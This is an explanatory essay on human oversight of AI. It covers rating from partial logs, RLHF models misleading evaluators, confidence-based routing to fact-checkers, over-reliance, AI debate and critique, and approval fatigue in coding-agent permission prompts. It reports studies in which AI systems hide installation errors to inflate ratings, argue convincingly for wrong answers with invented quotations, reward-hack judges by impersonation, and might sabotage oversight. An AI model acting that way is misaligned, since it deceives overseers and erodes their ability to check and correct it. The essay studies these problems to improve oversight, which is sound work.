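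Combining the answers is also harder than it looks when they share an assumption. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be scheming or not, and ten studies each double the odds that it isn't. If the studies are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 and the risk of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies show nothing. The risk is then

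0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, fifty times higher, even if nobody made a mistake in any single study.

Bowkis and colleagues themselves give the main reply to the first part of their argument, which is that decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They call it an open question how often this is true of AI safety research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) gives some reason for optimism about experimental safety research, because people have a fairly good record of evaluating ordinary science. Carlsmith expects conceptual work to be harder to evaluate, because people can do little except think about it, but argues that automated experiments could help with that too.

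Decomposition can also show whether a disagreement matters. With the earlier figures of $4,000 for a day's lost orders and $300 for a review, skipping the review is worthwhile if the risk is below 7.5%. Two engineers who estimate the risk at 2% and 7% disagree a lot, but both estimates support skipping the review. Estimates of 7% and 8% are much closer but lead to different decisions, so in that case the risk estimate is worth more time or another opinion.

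This reply is convincing when only a few parts are in dispute and people agree on how to combine them. It is weaker for a safety assessment whose conclusion depends mostly on contested judgments of relevance, or on an assumption that nobody thought to list as a part. People usually discover such mistakes when someone acts on the conclusion and it turns out to be wrong. The shop's agent can safely test the script on a copy of the database, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that there is no equally safe way to test whether a powerful AI system will misbehave once it is in use.

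## Which cases should go to people, and what should they be shown?

People can judge only what they see, however finely a designer divides a question. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), catching an AI's errors depends on whether they are detectable as well as on the overseer's ability. An engineer who could easily recognise a failed migration will still approve one if the log doesn't show the failure.

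### When hiding an error earns a better rating

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what an AI learns from overseers who see only part of what happened. In one example, an agent installs software and the overseer rates its work from a log. The agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If it does and the installation fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried to install the software.

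Suppose an overseer values a successful installation at 10, no attempt at 0, a reported failure at −5, and a hidden failure at −6 because it is harder to fix. Suppose also that, when the log shows nothing, the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it made no attempt. The overseer then gives a rating of 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2, which is much better than the −5 for a reported failure.

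If half of all attempts succeed, an agent that reports its errors gets an average rating of 2.5, which is also its true value. An agent that hides them gets an average rating of 4.4 but has a true value of 2, so training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. Reporting would earn higher ratings only if the overseer were more than 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The AI earns better ratings by making the overseer overestimate its work. They also describe overjustification, in which the AI gives up something of value so that the overseer won't underestimate its work. For example, if successful installations normally print no message, and a sceptical overseer takes silence to mean that the AI did nothing, the AI will learn to print long logs that nobody wants to read.

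They prove that if training on such ratings favours behaviour that is not really the best, at least one of these problems must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the overseer. It rests on a simple identity:

average rating = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If the favoured behaviour is rated higher than the best behaviour but has a lower true value, its rating must be either a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate than the best behaviour's rating.

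One remedy is to build the overseer's beliefs into the training, so that it accounts for what that person infers from an empty log. In four simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best behaviour. The corrected version found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these to luck. The method requires knowing what each overseer believes, and some ambiguity can remain even then. For example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so ratings can't show which the overseer would prefer. Where possible, it is simpler to keep a log that the agent can't edit.

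### Wrong answers that pass inspection

People can also miss errors when they have all the evidence but too little time to examine it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long story, and ten students ten minutes to check each computer program. Small language models produced the answers and programs, both before and after being trained for approval. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

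| Share of wrong work that people accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story answers, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story answers, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, but they argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing evidence, some of it invented or selectively quoted from the story. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become lazier.

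Later work casts doubt on the explanation. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the stories. A model trained this way can still learn to sound convincing, but it has little chance to learn to answer correctly.

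Chandna and his co-authors repeated the training with the general reward model, using full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model. Wen's team told them it had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators can't read everything either, but the original paper does not mention this.

People accepted more wrong answers after the training, so the experiment still shows that training can make errors harder to catch. But it is weak evidence that this happens when training is done properly. The flaw illustrates the problem Lang and colleagues describe, because a reward model without access to the story can reward only how convincing an answer sounds.

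### Sending people the uncertain cases

Giving people enough time and evidence takes a lot of resources, so it makes sense to reserve their attention for the cases where it helps most. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested a way of choosing these cases. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini's replies to real users. Trained fact-checkers then established whether each sentence was accurate.

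The researchers also built an AI fact-checker, which split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what the quotations showed and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of usable runs that reached this verdict.

The AI was right 87.7% of the time. The 475 people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time on average, and their majority vote 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%). However, on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. The researchers therefore used the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest. The benefit of routing cases in this way is

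gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

which here is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because the AI was already confident, and usually right, about most sentences.

### Ten ways to show the same case

The formula suggests that helping people with the routed sentences would raise accuracy further. But the help came from the same AI, which was worse than people on those sentences. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with none, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table shows how each kind affected accuracy on the 280 sentences when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong. "No clear change" means the difference from unaided raters was not statistically significant.

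| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
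| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Better (86%) | Worse (about 45%) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is implied by the group's other figures. These raters were the most accurate group when the AI was right, but much less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, accepting an AI's suggestion when one's own judgment would have been better. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters. Search results with quotations raised accuracy to 73.3%, the only significant improvement.

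An example from the paper suggests why quotations worked better. To help someone check whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, the AI found quotations stating that adults need 40 milligrams a day and that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8. A rater who sees only these quotations must draw their own conclusion, and can get it right even if the AI didn't. Adding the AI's verdict lets the rater skip that step, which is risky on sentences where the AI is wrong 40% of the time.

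Quotations also make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

Raters over-relied on the information even though they saw warnings in several places on their screens that it could be misleading. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right, but those who saw verdicts with reasoning relied on them as much as before.

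The advantage of quotations is less certain than it looks in the table. Even if none of the nine displays had any effect, there was nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one would differ this much from no help by luck. Quotations were also not significantly better than most of the other displays. Some displays in the "no clear change" rows may do harm, because the estimated harm from one of them was almost as large as from showing a verdict with confidence. The evidence for over-reliance is much stronger for displays that showed both the reasoning and the verdict.

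### What changed with practice

To get enough answers for a majority vote, the researchers ran the quotation display again. The majority was right on 84.5% of the routed sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. This figure overstates the benefit of the quotations because people from earlier rounds could take part again, whereas the unaided raters who produced the 89.3% were new to the study.

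In a later wave, unaided raters from the same pool averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. Routing still helped, giving 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations. But on the routed sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, did worse on these sentences than unaided raters (70.0% against 74.1%).

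Better raters have less to gain from an assistant and more to lose by following it, so a display that helped beginners can become harmful as raters improve, even if the AI stays the same. To detect this, developers should keep randomly assigning some raters to work without help. Every kind of help also slowed people down, so a display that no longer improves accuracy wastes their time.

### Mistakes the AI is sure about

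Routing by confidence works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, which is why Xu and colleagues gained just 0.4 percentage points from it. Jain's team had a better measure of confidence, but it still missed more than half of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of these were among the 280 that went to people. Even if people had judged all 280 correctly, the other 125 errors would have limited overall accuracy to about 93.5%.

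This experiment measured the AI's confidence by how often it gave the same verdict when asked again. An AI that consistently gave the same wrong verdict would therefore be rated as confident. A designer can check for such errors by also sending people a random sample of the confident cases. In this experiment, a sample of 100 would have contained about eight mistakes.

The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so it may work less well on new ones. A range of thresholds below 0.74 gave some improvement, so the whole gain is unlikely to have come from a lucky choice. Still, a developer should set the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another.

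Confidence is even less useful if the AI is hiding something. Jain and colleagues warn that future systems may sabotage the rating process. A system that gave the same false verdict on every run would appear confident, so that case would never be sent to people.

### Evidence from a system that may mislead

The quotations in Jain's experiment came from an AI that was trying to check facts, and a program verified that each one appeared word for word in the search results. This check prevents invented statistics like those that convinced some of Wen's evaluators, but it doesn't prevent selective quotation, because the AI still chose what to show.

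Suppose the shop owner's agent loses 50 of 10,000 orders in a migration and displays 20 that arrived intact. Everything on the screen is true, so the owner will probably approve. If the owner instead chooses 20 orders at random, there is about a 10% chance of finding a missing one. With 500 orders, the chance is about 92%. A separate program that compares all the orders and shows the owner any differences would be better still.

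Experiments with an honest but fallible assistant can't show how well people resist misleading evidence. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, and they acknowledge that the quotations may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong, which would explain why the quotations did no harm. A stronger test would have an AI choose real quotations to support a false verdict, then measure how often people accept that verdict. Showing people the best evidence for both sides, which is the idea behind debate, might help.

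### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Sometimes the overseer has to see the AI's suggestion, for example when their job is to approve it, but the interface can still make them think before they accept it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and was wrong a quarter of the time.

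Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to stop them from agreeing automatically. They either gave their own answer first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start chose the right ingredient to replace 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI. The three designs raised the 8% to 27% on average, and reduced the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. They prevented some over-reliance, but people would still have done better on these meals without the AI.

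Across all meals, however, the three designs were no more accurate than showing the suggestion immediately (57% against 56%). Together, these figures imply that people also rejected more good suggestions, choosing correctly about 67% of the time instead of 72% when the AI was right. With a gain of 19 points when the AI is wrong and a loss of 5 when it is right, the designs raise overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the same gains and losses applied to the sentences that Jain's team sent to people, where the AI was wrong 40% of the time, accuracy would rise by four or five points. This is a rough extrapolation from meals to fact-checking, but it suggests using such designs mainly for the cases where the AI is least reliable.

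People found the three designs more complex, and tended to like and trust a system less when they did better on the cases it got wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that giving one's own answer first works better than waiting. Answering first also can't help someone who has no basis for an answer, like the shop owner with the migration script.

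The results vary between settings. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen tested whether the AI or the clinician should give an opinion first, using 70 clinicians. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with traditional resources. In both orders the AI also wrote a synthesis, which may have reduced the effect of who went first.

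An AI can also sometimes withhold its advice, but this affects how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. When the AI sometimes withheld advice, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgment. Other participants tended to accept less.

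The researchers withheld advice at random and kept its quality the same in both groups, so better advice can't explain the difference. But because the advice was always sound, the experiment can't show whether the self-described experts would also have accepted more bad advice. A developer who has an AI advise only on selected cases should therefore include some wrong advice in the tests and check the results separately for experts and beginners.

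## Does hearing AI systems argue both sides help people judge?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person decides which has won, and the winner is rewarded. An AI that chooses what evidence to show can leave out whatever counts against its answer, but in a debate its opponent has a reason to present that evidence. The person judges whose argument survives the other's objections instead of having to judge directly whether an answer is right.

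Judging a debate can be much easier than answering the original question. Like decomposition, debate breaks the question into parts, but an opponent picks which part to check. Suppose one AI says that a shop's 1,024 orders last year came to $51,300, and another disagrees. The first must split the total into a subtotal for each half of the list. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and the second AI says which. They split that half again, and after ten splits they are arguing about a single order. The owner can then settle the dispute by looking up what that customer paid, without adding anything up.

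The hope is that two equally capable debaters will both do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*). This requires lies to be easier to refute than to tell convincingly, which is true in arithmetic, but most questions are less clear-cut.

### Debates about a hidden text

The 2018 paper tested the idea with an AI judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them, each arguing for a different digit. But random selection is a weak baseline. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a rerun that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Once the judges had trained on the evidence each method produced, debate did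 about as well as consultancy.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites two studies from 2022 in which people argued for one or two rounds without significantly improving judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports better results with skilled human debaters, who could read a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

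In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and submit the most persuasive one. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

Debate helps more when the judge can't see the story, because a judge who has seen none of the text gains from almost any genuine quotation. Kenton and colleagues used AI judges and found that debate did not consistently beat answering directly when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The shop owner's position with the migration script is closer to that of these judges.

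### Ten unfamiliar topics

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text. They picked ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each topic, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up because such flights weren't viable.

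Participants picked a statement, rated their confidence, read a debate and picked again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In the consultancy condition, participants questioned a single AI, which defended the false statement half the time.

The researchers also balanced participants' starting beliefs. They first asked each person which of two general claims about the topic was true, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't, and kept roughly equal numbers of people who were right and wrong. This let them see whether debate corrects more mistakes than it causes. The paper reports 507 participants in five experiments and gives detailed results for 493 of them.

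| What people did | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI (consultancy) | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the same topic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI systems | 105 people | 50.5% | 57.1% |
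| Majority vote of three people who read the same debate | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same vote, weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The best evidence for debate is that people who started out wrong changed their minds more often than people who started out right. Of the 54 people in the second row who started with the wrong statement, 19 switched, compared with 4 of the 38 who started with the right one. In consultancy, people dropped wrong answers (16 of 39) about as often as right ones (18 of 41), as they would if they followed whatever the AI told them. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

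Still, 57.6% is a poor score on a two-way choice. It means 53 of 92 people answered correctly, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The group also happened to start low. The people who went on to discuss their debates had answered once more before the discussion, so their answers can be added in. Accuracy across all 324 people rose from 48% to 59%. The final score is clearly better than guessing, but the gain is ten points instead of sixteen.

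The voting results need similar care because the researchers formed the groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, so the members never voted together. Weighted voting was right in 47 of 72 groups (65.3%), only two more than a plain majority vote. Even with weighted voting, groups in which most members had started with the wrong general belief were right 44% of the time. Discussion with other people did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after), though it made participants more confident.

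People's confidence was a better guide to whether they were right after a debate than after consultancy. In the debate and group-discussion experiments, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more after reading the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. A developer could therefore train only on the confident verdicts, though this would mean discarding many answers.

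Scores may have been low partly because participants couldn't look anything up. In the supersonic debate, one side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that no aircraft could reliably fly at supersonic speeds for commercial use. The dispute had narrowed to a single checkable point, as intended, but the rules forbade checking it. Someone who had never heard of Concorde could only decide which AI sounded more believable. The researchers also wrote the statements without having experts verify them, and some of the "true" ones are arguable, such as the claim that 3D printing has already enabled people to make human organs.

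AI judges had mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance.

### When the AI picks its own answer

A consultant who must defend a false answer half the time is a weak baseline for debate. In open consultancy, the AI instead gives its best answer, as it does in ordinary use. That answer is usually right, and the overseer knows this.

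In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

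GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. People finished at 74% without the list and 73% with it, so accepting every answer unread would have worked as well and taken 16 fewer hours. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was larger when it was right. People often explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. Experts reviewed the research questions for the twelve items GPT-4 got wrong and thought that only 39% would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

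The same paper suggests another explanation for part of Bowman and colleagues' finding that people with a chat model did better than either the model or people alone. On the MMLU exam questions, people were most often right when they asked the model nothing, and less often right the longer they talked to it. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, which would raise their scores even if they detected none of the model's errors. Hard questions also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern is only suggestive, and it did not appear in the story task.

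Debate could point out the contradiction that Recchia's freelancers missed, but there is little evidence so far that it helps people judge. In a pilot with 192 people and GPT-3.5, people who also saw a short argument for each side were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone. One-turn debates made no clear difference in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study either. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which human judges using any such method beat open consultancy with a leading model.

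Some debates with AI judges have passed this harder test. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem and a critic agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. With a simpler prompt, the gain in one of these three pairings was only 7 points.

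The judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. Critics helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by trying an input that the critic said would break the program. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test whether both conditions hold before relying on a critic.

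In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models using an AI judge's verdicts as rewards. A model that argued alone learned reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task well. Its tricks included impersonation and writing that the judge was already convinced. Training with an opponent reduced the hacking. With a weakened judge, letting the first model answer its opponent's objections raised accuracy nearly to what a stronger judge achieved without that extra turn. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they didn't train any models, so the two results are compatible.

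### How few judgments a debate needs

Theoretical results are much more encouraging than the experiments with people. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the fewest bits, or yes-or-no facts, a judge can inspect and still decide correctly whenever the honest side debates well.

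Their main method is cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had worked on at OpenAI in 2019. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation. The other, Bob, either accepts it or names one step that doesn't follow. The judge reads the number of that step, then Alice's result for it and the two earlier results it depends on. If a calculation has s steps, the number of bits the judge reads is at most

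log₂(s) + 3

For a calculation of a billion steps, this is about 33 bits. Thirty of them only identify which step to check, so the judge only has to decide whether that step follows from two others. Doubling the calculation's length adds one bit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for every problem that debates of reasonable length can settle. For an input of a million bits, a question that depends on the whole input takes at least 20 queries, and the number rises with the length of the calculation the judge would otherwise do. A calculation of a trillion steps takes 43. Their statement that a million-bit input would take only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, is therefore too strong, though even 43 queries require very little reading.

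The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies a fixed rule without error. It also assumes that the question can be written as a calculation. The question "Is this loss acceptable to the owner?" cannot be written that way, and the researchers list questions about human values among their open problems.

### Arguments too long for anyone to check

Cross-examination fails if Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Bob can only guess, with a 1% chance of picking the false step. If the judge sides with Alice whenever Bob fails to find a flaw, she wins 99 times in 100. But if the judge distrusts any argument that long, honest debaters can't prove anything complicated.

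*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each part. Alice then picks one part and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part alone.

In the example, Bob can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

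0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

which is too low to support the conclusion. Alice can't show that any particular figure is too low, because she doesn't know which steps are sound. The argument fails although nobody has found the flaw.

The same move can hurt an honest Alice. If each step were really 99.9% certain, the whole argument would have about a 90% chance of holding. If a dishonest Bob says each step is 99% certain, that chance falls to 37%, and Alice has to prove a difference of less than one percentage point per step. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions still hold when the estimates change slightly.

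One way to make an argument stable is to give several independent pieces of evidence for each part and follow what the majority of them support. But according to *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, no set of questions to the judge can verify that the pieces are independent. The ten safety studies in the earlier example, which all rely on one theory, would look like a stable argument until the theory failed.

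### Mistakes that a debater can look for

Debate has an advantage over ordinary decomposition if people make random mistakes. In the earlier nine-part example, the final answer was right only 63% of the time when each part was judged with 95% accuracy. If a debate left the judge only one step to check, the final answer would be right 95% of the time, provided the honest side can always find the step that matters. But debaters influence which step the judge checks, and training rewards them for finding questions on which the judge errs in their favour.

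Suppose a judge is wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, and a dishonest debater can steer the dispute toward any of 200 questions. There is an 87% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues more generally that trained debaters may ask people questions very unlike the ones they normally answer, so a low error rate on normal questions is little assurance that people will answer the debaters' questions correctly.

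The post proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge on a small share of questions, such as 1%. The defender then wins only with an argument that would hold even if the judge were wrong about any 1% of questions. A commenter replied that far fewer than 1% of all questions may be relevant to a given claim, so the attacker could overrule the judge on all of them. This objection seems serious to me only if the attacker can choose the questions after seeing the claim, which the post doesn't specify.

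 Its more detailed version does begin with the question being debated, which favours the commenter.

Another proposal is to use a diverse jury. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), as described by Carro and colleagues, argues that this could make such mistakes harder to exploit. If three jurors each independently erred on 1% of questions, the debater's chance of finding a question that fools the majority would fall from 87% to about 6%. If all three shared half of their mistakes, the chance would still be about 64%.

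Carro and colleagues tested juries of AI models and found that seven copies of one model were no more accurate than three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member juries of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but made juries of identical models slightly less accurate. In the identical juries, outnumbered members gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Members of the mixed juries also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. Its debaters also did not learn to exploit the judges, so it can't show whether juries reduce that danger, as they are meant to.

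### Judging one alleged flaw

A critique is a simpler alternative to a debate. An AI points out one flaw in a piece of work, and a person answers the question "Is this flaw real?" Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave their AI judges most of the benefit of a full debate.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, showed that critiques written by a model also help people. The critiques helped them find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. Even large models sometimes failed to describe problems they appeared able to recognise.

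In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to critique code. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Having people judge the reported bugs was therefore useful, at least when those people could read code.

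Whether the shop owner could do it depends on the flaw. If a critic says that the migration script drops discount codes containing a hyphen, the owner can look for one in the test copy. Suppose a critic finds a checkable flaw of this kind in 80% of dangerous scripts, and the owner correctly dismisses every false alarm. If no alleged flaw turns out to be real, the probability that the script is safe rises from 90% to

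0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.98

which is about what the database engineer's approval was worth. But the 80% has to come from testing the critic on scripts with known faults, and a critic built from the same model as the agent may miss the faults that the agent missed.

When a critique is too hard to judge, another AI can criticise it. Xueru Wen and colleagues' *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested whether each level of critique is easier to judge than the one before, and reported encouraging results with human judges. People at later levels also have more earlier work to compare, so a fair test must give everyone the same amount of help and time. The chain is useful to the owner only if it ends in something the owner can check, like the discount code. If the critic instead reports that two parts of the script may write to the same record at once,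 a second AI's opinion of that report is no easier for the owner to check than the script itself.

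## What should a working AI agent ask the person it works for?

An agent in the middle of a task mostly asks people for permission, and they nearly always give it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed.

An approval rate of 97% would be fine if 97% of the requests deserved approval. To find out whether people notice one that doesn't, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked the command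 in 937 of 1,053 cases (89%).

The testers would also have added very little to the automated check. They stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Ordinary users may do better than 13.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose, and some may have correctly guessed that nothing they approved could do harm. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which probably made them easier for an automated check to catch than an action that is harmful only in one user's circumstances. And Anthropic sells the product, which is more attractive if users can leave it running for hours.

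Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This difference supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The rejections show that users engage with plans, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones, so we can't tell whether users judge plans correctly. A user may reject a sound plan because it is badly explained, or accept one that will delete their data.

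### Too many questions, or the wrong ones

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is called approval fatigue. People who have approved many harmless requests stop examining new ones, much as survey respondents settle for good-enough answers late in a long questionnaire. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

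Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why testers missed 83% of the commands when they had seen few prompts. Asking less often therefore solves only part of the problem. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session and its user behaves like the testers. If it asks about every action, most prompts come after the fiftieth, and the user stops perhaps 7% of the dangerous ones. Now suppose that an automated check picks out ten actions for the user, including 89% of the dangerous ones. The user is still fresh and stops

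0.89 × 0.17 ≈ 0.15

or about 15% of them. Asking a twentieth as often doubles the protection, but 85% of the dangerous actions still go ahead. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also finds, in a model of a reviewer who tires, that sending people more actions can make an agent less safe. No people took part in that study.

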